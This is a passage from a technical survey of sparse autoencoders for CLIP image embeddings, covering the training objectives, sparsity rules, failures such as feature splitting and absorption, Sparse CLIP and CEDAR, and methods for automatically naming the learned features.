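Training starts with a large collection of images, which need no labels. The researcher runs each image through CLIP's image encoder once and stores the embedding, leaving CLIP unchanged. Zaigrajew and colleagues used CC3M, about three million captioned images from the web, and ignored the captions for most of their SAEs. They subtracted the average embedding from each one and rescaled the results so that a typical embedding had a length of about 28, the square root of 768, the number of dimensions.

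The researcher then chooses a sparsity rule and a width, which is the number of features. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried widths of 8, 16 and 32 times the embedding's dimension, or 6,144 to 24,576 features. They trained the SAEs on a single GPU for 30 passes through the data (20 for the widest SAEs), which took far less computing than training CLIP did.

After training, the researcher counts the dead features, checks whether the reconstructed embeddings still work like the originals, and looks at the images that activate each feature most strongly. The researcher can't tell before this step whether any feature responds to a particular concept, such as snow.

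### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. For an embedding $x$ and $m$ features, it computes

$$a=\text{ReLU}(W(x-b)+c),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_k d_k$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of the matrix $W$ belongs to one feature, and the feature's activation $a_k$ is high when the embedding points in the direction of that row. The vector $c$ raises or lowers the bar for each feature, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second equation is the decoder, which adds up the dictionary vectors $d_k$ in proportion to the activations. The offset $b$ starts near the centre of the training embeddings. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and all the dictionary vectors to lower a loss, which in the simplest version is

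$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_k a_k$$

averaged over the training images. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the first term rules out sparse descriptions that lose the original embedding, and the second rules out using many small activations for every example.

This is almost the same objective as SpLiCE's, with two changes. The dictionary vectors are now learned, and the encoder computes the activations in one step instead of solving an optimisation problem for every image. The encoder is faster, but *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may miss the best sparse description.

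Zaigrajew and colleagues fix the length of every dictionary vector at one. Otherwise, training could halve every activation and double the length of every dictionary vector, which would lower the penalty without making the description simpler.

### Four ways to keep features inactive

The loss above uses an L1 penalty, whose main drawback is shrinkage. The penalty pulls activations towards zero, just as it lowered SpLiCE's weights for dog and snow in the earlier example, so the SAE underestimates how strongly concepts are present and can miss faint ones.

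TopK SAEs drop the penalty, so it no longer shrinks the activations. Instead, they keep the $k$ largest activations for each image and set the rest to zero. But this gives a photograph of an empty sky as many features as one of a crowded market, and if $k$ is too small for the market, the SAE has to leave something out or combine several things in one feature. TopK also tends to leave features dead, because a feature that is never among the $k$ largest gets no training signal.

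BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between images. For a batch of $B$ images, it keeps the $kB$ largest activations in the whole batch, so a photo of a market can use more features than a photo of the sky as long as the average is $k$. The number of features an image gets during training then depends on the other images in its batch. After training, the SAE needs a fixed activation threshold to process a single image.

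Zaigrajew and colleagues propose a Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls. It applies TopK several times to the same image with increasing values of $k$, rebuilds the embedding each time, and adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\lVert x-\hat x_i\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the embedding rebuilt from the $k_i$ strongest features. For the narrowest SAE, $k$ starts at 64 and rises to the full 6,144. The 64 strongest features must give a reasonable reconstruction on their own, which should push broad content into them and leave the details to weaker features. The weights $\alpha_i$ can be equal ("uniform weighting") or larger for small $k$ ("reverse weighting"). After training, the SAE can run without TopK and use every feature with a positive ReLU output. The extra reconstructions slow training, but using the trained SAE takes no more compute than usual.

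### Why sparsity could produce concepts, and when it won't

Like SpLiCE, an SAE assumes that each image contains only a few concepts and that each concept adds its own direction to the embedding. If so, the dictionary that describes each image with the fewest entries should consist of those directions. Following earlier work, Mencattini and colleagues interpret minimising the loss as finding the most probable activations, given Gaussian noise in the embeddings and a prior that favours sparse activations. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about images, and an SAE can recover concepts only to the extent that this assumption holds.

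As an example of what can go wrong, suppose "dog" is the direction (1, 0) and "snow" is the direction (0, 1). CLIP embeddings have length one, so a picture of a dog in snow is at about (0.71, 0.71).

Suppose most pictures show a dog or snow, but not both. If dog and snow have separate dictionary vectors, each of these pictures needs only one feature, with an activation of 1. A single merged vector at (0.71, 0.71) can get no closer to a picture of a dog alone than (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5. The SAE therefore learns separate features for dog and snow without being given labels for them.

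Now suppose that dogs and snow always appear together. Two separate features need activations of 0.71 each, for an L1 penalty of 1.41. One merged feature reconstructs the embedding just as well with a penalty of 1, so the SAE merges them. It can still merge them if their proportions vary somewhat between pictures. If the dog is more prominent and the embedding is (0.8, 0.6), separate features have a penalty of 1.4, while the merged feature has a penalty of 0.99 and leaves a squared error of 0.02. The merged feature then gives a lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.05. TopK doesn't penalize activations, so with $k=2$ and identical proportions in every picture, both solutions have the same loss.

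In a third case, dogs appear in many settings, but snow appears only with dogs. The pair of features with the lowest sparsity penalty is then "dog" and "dog in snow", because each picture needs only one of them, for a penalty of 1. The "dog" feature does not activate on pictures of dogs in snow, even though they show dogs.

Adding more features doesn't solve the problem either. If dogs and snow appear both separately and together, an SAE with room for a third feature can lower its L1 penalty by adding "dog in snow" to the other two. This is because, when dictionary vectors have length one, the activations can never sum to less than the length of the vector they rebuild, and they reach this minimum only when every active vector points the same way. With enough features, the L1 penalty would be lowest if every image had its own feature. Limited width forces the SAE to reuse features across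 images, and this reuse makes them look like concepts.

Which concepts emerge depends on what occurs together in the training images. Adding pictures of snowy mountains without dogs, for example, makes a separate snow feature more likely. Whoever chooses the images therefore influences which concepts the SAE finds, even without labelling anything. Even with suitable images, the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity may have features that each mix several meanings, as Mencattini and colleagues note.

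### Splitting, absorption and merging

The SAE literature has names for these outcomes, although most of the evidence comes from language models. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as the replacement of one broad feature in a smaller SAE by several narrow features in a larger one, with little overlap between them. For example, an SAE might have features for many dog breeds but none for dogs in general. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry", and suggests investigating whether splitting is connected to the limited concept coverage it found in SAEs.

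Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on particular cases that a more specific feature has taken over. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a feature that seems to track cities in the United States but doesn't activate for New York and Detroit, which have features of their own. Absorption is easy to miss because the images that activate the general feature most strongly all fit its apparent meaning. The error appears only in images that should activate the feature but don't.

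For this reason, measuring either failure usually requires labels. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the first letter of words as its test concept. For absorption, it finds the features that best detect a letter and counts the words they miss. For splitting, it checks whether adding another feature raises the F1 score for detection by more than 0.03. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. First letters don't need to be labeled by hand, but running the same test for dogs in CLIP embeddings would require someone to mark which images contain dogs. So although an SAE can be trained without a concept dataset, finding the gaps in its features may require one.

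Chanin and colleagues study merging, which they call "hedging", in SAEs with too few features. They built artificial data from two perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with only one feature. When the directions occurred independently, the feature matched the first direction exactly. When the second direction occurred only alongside the first, in 20% of cases, the feature contained about a quarter as much of the second direction as of the first. A higher L1 penalty didn't prevent this. When the second direction was twice as likely to occur if the first was present, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing, and an SAE with two features learned both directions correctly.

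That last result is encouraging for CLIP, because it suggests that an SAE can keep correlated concepts such as dogs and snow separate if each also appears alone and the SAE is wide enough. The required width is hard to know, though. Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2b, added 64 features to each, and measured how far the existing dictionary vectors shifted along the new ones. A shift suggests that the old features had included some of the new features' content. The shift became much smaller as the width rose from 128 to 65,536 features, but never reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs seemed to merge features more than L1 SAEs did.

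Widening an SAE therefore reduces merging but increases absorption. Chanin and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase merging. In the design they study, a fixed small group of features must reconstruct every input by itself, so the group behaves like a very narrow SAE. Zaigrajew and colleagues' design for CLIP instead selects the strongest 64 of all 6,144 features for each image. This may avoid some of the merging, but there is also less reason to expect it to reduce absorption.

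Zaigrajew and colleagues checked their SAEs for redundancy by averaging the cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary vectors. The average was close to zero (0.001 to 0.004), which they interpret as high orthogonality, and they mention absorption as one possible reason it wasn't exactly zero. But 6,144 features form almost 19 million pairs, so the average would barely change even if every feature had several near-duplicates. *Tree SAE* uses a more sensitive measure, the similarity of each vector to its closest neighbour.

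Splitting is easiest to see in SAEs trained on patches, the small squares into which a vision model divides an image. Mencattini and colleagues show features for grass or a staircase that don't activate on some patches in the middle of the object, where other features activate instead. They attribute this partly to a loss that treats neighbouring patches as independent. Adding a term to the loss that encourages neighbours to share features improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. On patches from DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, it made features more interpretable but lost some fine spatial detail. The term can't be used on CLIP's final embedding, which is a single vector for the whole image and so has no neighbours.

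### A large run on LAION images

One openly released SAE from 2024 was trained on 5 million image embeddings from LAION-2B, a public collection of images and captions. The embeddings had 1,280 dimensions, and the SAE had 64 times as many features, or 81,920. About 26% of the features were dead. On average, about 60 features were active per image, and the reconstruction explained 65% of the variance in the embeddings.

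An earlier SAE by the same developer explained 88% of the variance, but it used too many features per image to make the embeddings easier to read. It had 163,840 features and was trained on 1.4 million ImageNet embeddings. About 65% of the features were dead, and *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10,000 of the rest were active on a single image, while the embedding itself has only 1,280 numbers. Explained variance is only informative alongside the number of active features, because an SAE that can use enough of them can reconstruct almost anything.

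Many of the features that activated most in the earlier SAE concerned image borders, compression artefacts and slight differences in light. These features are presumably present in CLIP's embeddings, and they emerged without anyone specifying them, but most people wouldn't call them concepts. For the later SAE, the developer compared several training runs by looking at samples of their features, because there was no good metric for interpretability. The developer's judgement of what looked meaningful therefore helped decide which features the released SAE has.

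### How ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka compare

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the sparsity rules. The table shows their results for SAEs with 6,144 features, trained on CC3M images and tested on ImageNet. "ReLU" means an SAE with an L1 penalty. "Unexplained variance" is the reconstruction error as a share of the variance in the embeddings, so 0 is perfect. "Neighbour agreement" measures how well the features preserve which images are most similar, and higher is better.

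| SAE | Share of activations that are zero | Unexplained variance | Neighbour agreement | Dead features in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 92.0% | 0.185 | 0.727 | 0 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 0.004 | 0.781 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 0.172 | 0.762 | 335 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 0.011 | 0.874 | 296 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 82.9% | 0.007 | 0.809 | 4 |
| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 74.8% | 0.002 | 0.848 | 22 |

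The ReLU SAEs are either sparse or accurate, but not both. The Matryoshka SAEs give a better compromise between the two, as Zaigrajew and colleagues claim, but their advantage over TopK with $k=256$ is small on images. That TopK SAE has slightly more error, but also more zeros and better neighbour agreement. A classifier trained on the original embeddings predicted the same class for 98.7% of embeddings after they were rebuilt by either TopK with $k=256$ or the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE, compared with 93.0% for TopK with $k=64$.

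The shares of zeros in the table may not be reliable. If 64 of 6,144 features are active, 99.0% should be zero, and if 256 are active, 95.8% should be. The paper reports 95.0% and 90.0% without explaining the difference, so we can't tell from these figures how many features the TopK SAEs used. By its reported figure, the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE has about 1,050 active features per image, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding. Even if that figure were off by as much as the TopK ones, hundreds of features would still be active. That is too many to read as a list of concepts, although the strongest few may still be informative.

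Wider SAEs look sparser than they are for a similar reason. With 24,576 features, the reverse-weighted Matryoshka's share of zeros rises to 92.7%, but its number of active features also rises by roughly 70%, to about 1,800 (7.3% of 24,576). Zaigrajew and colleagues present the higher share of zeros as an improvement, along with the fall in unexplained variance to 0.003. At this width, 9,347 features (38%) of the TopK SAE with $k=64$ were dead in training, compared with 142 for the Matryoshka.

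Zaigrajew and colleagues also rebuilt each image's embedding from only its strongest features. With very few features, the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than a TopK SAE trained with $k=32$, but they kept improving as more were added, while the TopK SAE soon levelled off. This supports the idea that the Matryoshka SAEs' weaker features add useful detail, but it doesn't establish that the strong features are broad concepts and the weak ones narrower versions of them, which is what "hierarchical" suggests.

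The Matryoshka SAE has less of an advantage in a separate comparison. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of SAE on ImageNet and removed weak activations from each until all four left the same share of variance unexplained. At 25% unexplained, BatchTopK needed an average of 4.2 active features per image, TopK 7.0, the Matryoshka 8.1 and ReLU 27.3. A person could read this many features, unlike the hundreds in the earlier comparison, but the reconstruction is much worse. The best SAE therefore depends on whether the user wants short descriptions or faithful embeddings.

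Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that tightly restricted TopK SAEs combine several meanings in one feature and activate it strongly, so very large activations can be a warning sign. They tried capping the activations smoothly by replacing each $a_k$ with $s\tanh(a_k/s)$, where $s$ is the upper limit. In the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE with 12,288 features, the cap reduced dead features from 124 to 66 and raised the unexplained variance only from 0.005 to 0.007. They did not test whether the capped features were easier to interpret.

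### Training on captions instead of images

Because CLIP places text in the same space as images, an SAE trained on one can also process the other. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran their image-trained SAEs on caption embeddings, centring the image and caption embeddings separately. The uniform Matryoshka SAE left 2.6% of the variance unexplained on text, compared with 0.2% on images. On text, it did much better than the TopK SAE with $k=256$, which left 36.6% unexplained, and slightly better than the ReLU SAE with $\lambda=0.003$, which left 4.1%.

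They also trained Matryoshka SAEs on the CC3M captions alone. The table gives the results with uniform weighting.

| Training data | Unexplained variance on text | Unexplained variance on images | Zeros on images | Dead features in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.026 | 0.002 | 74.8% | 22 |
| Captions | 0.001 | 0.015 | 79.9% | 0 |

Each SAE had the lowest reconstruction error on the kind of data it was trained on, but switching to the other kind raised the error less for the caption-trained SAE. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore recommend training on text when the SAE has to handle both. This has a drawback for someone who wants concepts to emerge from images, because an SAE trained on captions learns its features from what people chose to write. That brings back the influence of language that training on images was supposed to reduce. Low error on both images and captions also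 doesn't show that an SAE uses the same features for each. According to Qin and colleagues, an earlier study of SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of images and text together found that most features responded to only one of the two.

### Building sparsity into CLIP

CLIP's training does not make its embeddings sparse, so an SAE has to disentangle them afterward. Qin and colleagues avoid this step by training a new CLIP model with sparse embeddings. They widen the final layer 72-fold, from 768 to 55,296 dimensions, and apply ReLU so that no value is negative. The model still learns by matching images to captions, without a decoder or reconstruction loss.

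These changes produce sparsity because the contrastive loss pushes images and unrelated captions apart. When all coordinates are zero or positive, two embeddings can have zero similarity only if no coordinate is active in both, so unrelated inputs need to use different coordinates. The ReLU also ties the embeddings to a particular set of axes. In ordinary CLIP, rotating all the embeddings leaves the loss unchanged, so no set of axes is special. With the ReLU, such a rotation would generally make some coordinates negative, and a ReLU's outputs can't be negative.

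In small experiments with 15 million image-text pairs, widening the layer improved accuracy only with ReLU. Adding an L1 penalty or using TopK gave less accurate models than ReLU alone. Qin and colleagues suggest that both methods make the embeddings sparse too early in training, before the model has learned enough. They then trained two full-size models on 2.2 billion pairs. The less sparse model had 0.66% of its coordinates active. Its accuracy without labelled examples averaged 75.6% on six image collections, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data. On ImageNet alone it was slightly worse (77.1% against 78.0%).

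The sparse model was also worse at matching images with captions. It ranked the right caption first for 59.9% of COCO images, down from 62.7%. Qin and colleagues think it may mainly represent the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things. If so, the sparse embedding of a dog in snow might represent the dog well but the snow poorly, which would be a serious drawback for a method meant to list an image's concepts.

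Sparse CLIP compared interpretability by using OpenAI's original CLIP to measure the similarity between images that activate the same feature. The average similarity on ImageNet was 0.559 for the sparser model, which had about 344 active features per image, 0.519 and 0.521 for two openly available SAEs, and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The differences favour Sparse CLIP, but the SAEs were trained on other versions of CLIP, and one used activations from an inner layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with sparsity. A feature for one breed of dog also scores higher on this measure than a feature for dogs in general, so splitting general features into narrower ones could raise the score.

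Sparse CLIP lets researchers follow its features through training, which helps them study how concepts emerge. Most features responded to both images and text after only 1% of training, but their meanings often changed later. One feature first responded to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Qin and colleagues don't know whether such changes reflect better knowledge or noise. In either case, it is hard to see this feature's final meaning as a concept that was in the data from the start.

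The approach requires training a new CLIP model, so it doesn't explain the ones people already use. It also adds 14% more parameters to the image encoder, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these might account for some of the accuracy gains. They could not go beyond 72 times the original width because wider embeddings did not fit in the GPUs' 80 GB of memory.

### Rotating the embedding instead of expanding it

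Kubaty and colleagues question whether extra features are necessary. Their method, CEDAR, leaves CLIP unchanged and learns a rotation of its embeddings. The rotation keeps all 768 dimensions but is meant to concentrate most of the information about each image in a few coordinates.

The method subtracts the average embedding $b$, applies a rotation $U$, keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values, and rotates back:

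$$\hat x=U^{-1}\,\Pi_k\big(U(x-b)\big)+b$$

Here $\Pi_k$ sets all but the $k$ largest coordinates to zero. Training chooses $U$ to minimise the difference between $\hat x$ and $x$. It starts by keeping all the coordinates, gradually reduces $k$ to 10, and then varies $k$ at random so that the result doesn't depend on one value. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the method can't make a coordinate seem important just by stretching it. Keeping all 768 coordinates recovers the original embedding exactly, but the description is then no longer sparse.

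At 35% unexplained variance, CEDAR needed 2.7 coordinates per image, compared with 1.6 features for BatchTopK and 3.4 for the Matryoshka. At 25%, it needed 11.5, more than either. Comparing counts alone is slightly unfair to CEDAR, because identifying one of 768 coordinates takes less information than identifying one of 6,144 features. Kubaty and colleagues correct for this by calculating $\log\binom{n}{k}$, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $k$ active units out of $n$. On that measure, CEDAR does better than the Matryoshka at both levels but still worse than BatchTopK.

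In a user study, 23 people saw eight images, each with five concepts from CEDAR and five from a Matryoshka SAE, and tended to prefer CEDAR's. The embeddings came from CoCa, a model related to CLIP. Both methods named their concepts from a fixed vocabulary, so the preference might reflect better names as much as better features, and eight images are too few to tell.

Kubaty and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent entanglement in these embeddings comes from the choice of axes, not from a lack of dimensions. Their results make this plausible for the strongest content of an image. But a rotation offers only 768 axes, all at right angles, so similar concepts such as "husky" and "wolf" can't each have an axis that exactly matches their direction. The coordinates can also be negative, so the two ends of one axis may represent different things. Kubaty and colleagues acknowledge that using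 only rotations limits what the method can express, and they propose more flexible invertible transformations as a next step.

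## Naming the features that were found

Training gives each feature a number but no name. For example, someone had to work out that feature 3552 in one of Zaigrajew and colleagues' SAEs responds to smiling people. An SAE can have thousands of features, too many to look through by hand, so researchers usually name them automatically. Most of these methods choose each name from a predefined list of words.

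### Picking the nearest word

Rao and colleagues embed every word $v$ in a naming vocabulary $V$ with CLIP's text encoder $E_T$. Each feature gets the word with the highest cosine similarity to its dictionary vector $d_k$:

$$\text{name}(k)=\arg\max_{v\in V}\,\cos\big(d_k,E_T(v)\big)$$

The published formula has "arg min", which would pick the least similar word, but the rest of the paper makes clear that this is a misprint.

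The method needs no images and no further training. A feature's dictionary vector is what the SAE would reconstruct if only that feature were active, so naming the vector is like finding a one-word caption for an image of a single concept.

Every feature gets a name this way, even if no word fits. In their user study, Rao and colleagues showed participants a feature named "specified", whose images had nothing obvious in common. A close match can also mislead. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an SAE trained on data where dogs and snow always appeared together learned one merged feature at (0.71, 0.71). Its similarity is 0.71 to both "dog" and "snow", but 0.99 to "winter" at (0.6, 0.8). The feature would be named "winter" with a nearly perfect score, even though it also depends on a dog being present.

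### How the word list changes the names

The 20,000 names available to Rao and colleagues were all single words. Two features of their SAE were named "bridge", although the images for one showed arch bridges and those for the other showed suspension bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the more precise name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. Similarly, two features named "tree" were renamed "christmas tree" and "tree in field" when longer phrases were available, and "ornaments" and "branches" when "tree" was removed.

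The features themselves were the same throughout. This is an advantage over SpLiCE, where a missing word changes the weights of the other words in the decomposition. But someone who saw only the name "prague" would draw the wrong conclusion about what CLIP had recognised, and could not tell from the name that it was wrong.

### What people thought of the names

To test the names, Rao and colleagues ranked the 8,192 features of an SAE by how similar each dictionary vector was to its assigned word. They sampled five features each from the top 2,000, the middle 4,192 and the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they took nine of the CLIP embedding's 1,024 raw units, again split between high, intermediate and low matches.

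For each feature or unit, participants saw its name and a grid of 12 images, the four that activated it most in each of three datasets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a concept that a person could understand, and whether the name described it.

Participants found the SAE features more consistent than the raw units, and generally better named. Features less similar to their assigned word were less consistent, and the low-similarity group did poorly. Some features had consistent images but an inaccurate name, which suggests that the vocabulary lacked the right word.

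The study supports using the similarity score as a rough guide to which names to trust. But it covered only 15 SAE features, and the 22 participants answered a survey that Rao and colleagues circulated internally. The raw units also got their names from a different method, CLIP-Dissect, so comparing name accuracy tests the naming methods as well as the features.

A second test used SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs that people have labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues used those attributes as the vocabulary for naming features, dropped features that matched none of them well, and merged features with the same name. They then compared the attributes that the features detected in each image with the human labels, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The features averaged 18.3%, while comparing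 each image directly with the text embedding of each attribute scored 22.0%.

When the list of concepts was known in advance, CLIP's text encoder did better without the SAE. The SAE's score is still respectable, since it was not trained on these attributes, and it is above the 15.7 reported for an earlier method in a similar setting. Both methods used labelled images to set a detection threshold for each attribute, so neither score is entirely label-free.

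### Matching activations instead of directions

Comparing dictionary vectors with words works only if the vectors lie in a space that also contains text embeddings. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes a more general method that can name units in any vision network. It compares a unit's activations across many images with CLIP's scores for how well each candidate word matches those images.

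An older method, Network Dissection, needed images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each concept. CLIP-Dissect needs only a collection of unlabelled images and a list of words, and the two can come from different places. It has three steps:

1. CLIP scores every image against every word, which gives a table with one column per word.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researcher records how strongly each unit responds.
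3. Each unit gets the word whose column best matches its responses.

The obvious way to compare a column with a unit's responses is cosine similarity, but Oikarinen and Weng found that it performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. They score word $t$ for a unit as follows instead:

$$\log\prod_{x}\Big[1+p(x\in B)\,\big(p(t\mid x)-1\big)\Big]-\lambda\log p(t)$$

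Here $B$ is the set of images that strongly activate the unit, and $p(t\mid x)$ is CLIP's estimate of the probability that word $t$ fits image $x$. If an image is certainly outside $B$, its factor is 1, so it doesn't affect the score. If it is certainly inside, its factor is $p(t\mid x)$, so a word that doesn't fit the image lowers the score. The last term penalises words that suit almost any image.

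Oikarinen and Weng tested this method on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct name is the name of the class. They used a separate text model to measure how similar the assigned names were to the class names. The average similarity was 0.42 when the names came from a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000 words, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. Replacing the ImageNet pictures with the small photographs of CIFAR100 lowered the similarity for the 20,000-word list from 0.53 to 0.37. The method is therefore very accurate when the list already contains the answers and the images resemble the training data, but a researcher exploring unknown features can't count on these conditions.

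For inner units, which have no official name, the descriptions were judged a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. These were ordinary units, not SAE features. When the method is applied to CLIP, CLIP is both the model being studied and the model used to judge the names, so if it confuses two things, the names may reflect that confusion.

Qin and colleagues can name features even more simply, because their sparse version of CLIP has the same features for images and text. They feed in the vocabulary and name each feature after the words that activate it most. For most features, the top words and top images agree closely. Their "dog" feature responds to photographs, abstract logos and pictures of written text. The words and images for the "British" feature match less closely. Most of the words are names of cities, while the images include currency, buildings and food.

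### Why only 140 features got a valid name

Zaigrajew and colleagues used the nearest-word method with the most frequent single words in LAION captions, and tried to remove bad names with three tests. The best word had to have a cosine similarity above 0.42, and it had to be at least twice as similar as the next-best word. Each feature could also have only one word, the one with the highest similarity. The table shows how many matches passed each test, and how many passed all three, for SAEs with 6,144 features.

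| SAE | Similarity above 0.42 | Best word twice as similar as the next | One word per feature | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 3,308 | 380 | 2,740 | 97 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 896 | 395 | 2,372 | 29 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 3,797 | 1,322 | 2,557 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 943 | 1,579 | 1,883 | 134 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 1,136 | 1,429 | 1,628 | 140 |
| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 907 | 1,254 | 1,517 | 125 |

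The 140 valid names belong to the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE, which Zaigrajew and colleagues use for their applications. In their abstract, they mention "over 120" concepts without specifying the version, so the figure could refer to these 140 or to the uniform version's 125. Either way, only about 2% of the 6,144 features have a valid name.

The paper describes these counts as coming from 37,445 neurons, but the layer has only 6,144 features. The larger number may be the number of words in the vocabulary. If so, the similarity column counts words rather than features, and several words may match the same feature. This shouldn't affect the final column, because each feature can appear there only once.

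Strict tests partly explain the low yield. Without the rule about the runner-up, the reverse-weighted SAE would have 237 named features instead of 140. As the paper describes it, this rule compares each feature's two best words. It would usefully reject "winter" for the merged dog-and-snow feature, since 0.99 is less than twice 0.71. But it would also reject a good feature for the colour blue, because the vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", which are all suitable names.

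The 0.42 cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the SAE's offset $b$ from the word embeddings, as the method seems to require, even the best matches scored only about 0.15 to 0.2, so none would have passed. They chose not to subtract it because the higher scores corresponded to names that looked correct. More than 95% of words had the same best feature either way, but because the scores depend on this choice, 0.42 has no meaning outside this setup.

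The vocabulary is another likely cause. It contains only single words, so a feature for suspension bridges or a dog in snow can't get an exact name, and many of the words don't describe anything visible. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the vocabulary prevents firm conclusions about how many concepts the SAEs learned. Broad words are also a problem, because a word like "mammal" may be similar to both a cat feature and a dog feature. The researchers' manual check can help, since a feature whose best-matching words are all dog breeds, for example, may represent dogs in general.

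The number of valid names must also depend on the features themselves, because it varied between SAEs even though the vocabulary and tests were the same. It ranged from 238 for TopK with $k=64$ down to 8 for the least sparse ReLU SAE. Sparser SAEs generally had more named features, which supports the idea that sparsity makes features more specific. Increasing the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE from 6,144 to 24,576 features reduced the number of valid names from 140 to 121, or from 2.3% to 0.5% of its features. Feature splitting could explain this, since features for narrower concepts need longer names, but the extra features might also have no clear meaning.

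An SAE with more named features can still be worse in other respects. The TopK SAE with the most named features reconstructs embeddings much less accurately than the Matryoshka SAEs. The strongest activations in tightly restricted TopK SAEs also seldom came from features with valid names. With $k=32$, only 6 of the 113 activations above 15 came from such features, compared with 8 of 21 for the Matryoshka SAE. The numbers are small, but they fit the suspicion that tightly restricted TopK SAEs combine several meanings in one feature.

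So 140 is better read as the number of features that closely match a common word than as the number of concepts the SAE found. The user study by Rao and colleagues suggests that the rest are a mixture. Some of the poorly matched features in that study made no sense to people, while others had consistent images but the wrong name. To find the proportions, researchers would have to show people a random sample of the roughly 6,000 features that failed the tests.

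### Descriptions from a multimodal model

A multimodal model, which processes both images and text, can describe a feature without choosing from a predefined list of concepts. The researcher shows it the images that activate the feature most strongly and asks what they have in common. The model might answer "suspension bridge at night", for example.

However, images that activate a feature may share more than one property. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) give the example of a unit that responds to cartons, which the model may label "cat" if cats often sit in the cartons. They therefore add contrasting images, such as cats without cartons, to rule out the wrong label. For each strongly activating image, they find the most similar image whose activation is below the unit's average, then ask the model what the first set contains that the second lacks.

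The same idea improves methods that choose from a list. Let $p$ be the embedding of a strongly activating image and $q$ the embedding of its contrasting image, both of length one. Bouanani and colleagues replace $p$ with

$$p-\gamma\,(p\cdot q)\,q$$

which removes some or all of what the two images share, depending on $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1). They average the results over many pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and choose the word closest to the average.

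For example, let "carton" be (1, 0) and "cat" be (0, 1). A cat in a carton is at (0.71, 0.71), equally close to both words. If the contrasting image is a cat alone, at (0, 1), then $\gamma=1$ leaves (0.71, 0), which points towards "carton". In practice the two concepts' directions overlap, so a large $\gamma$ also removes part of the concept the researcher wants to name.

Bouanani and colleagues tested their approach on ordinary units and on features from SAEs trained on CLIP's internal activations, and report that it made names more specific and more faithful. But Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, had less success with a related method, which contrasts the activating images with real images that resemble them but lack the feature. On all three of their datasets, it produced worse descriptions than using contrasting images drawn at random.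 They suspect that few real images differ in only one concept.

The images that activate a feature most strongly may not be the best examples for naming it. In tissue slides, Meissen and colleagues found a feature for pale staining that could respond most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. Descriptions of features from tissue slides and satellite images were better when the examples came from a wider range of activations.

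### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

If suitable pairs of real images are rare, a researcher can generate them. Meissen and colleagues take an image's embedding and move it along the feature's direction, once to a high activation and once to a low one. A diffusion model trained to turn embeddings back into images then generates an image from each. For a feature that responds to glasses, the pair should show the same face with and without glasses, and the multimodal model only has to name the difference.

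To score a description, they give it to a multimodal model along with up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature, and ask which images fit. They then compute an F1 score by comparing the answers with the feature's actual activations. Guessing would score about 50%. The table shows the average F1 score across the features of the SAEs trained on each dataset. The embeddings came from DINOv3 for faces and satellite images and from a specialised medical model for tissue, not from CLIP.

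| Contrasting images | Artificial faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random real images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Generated pairs | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

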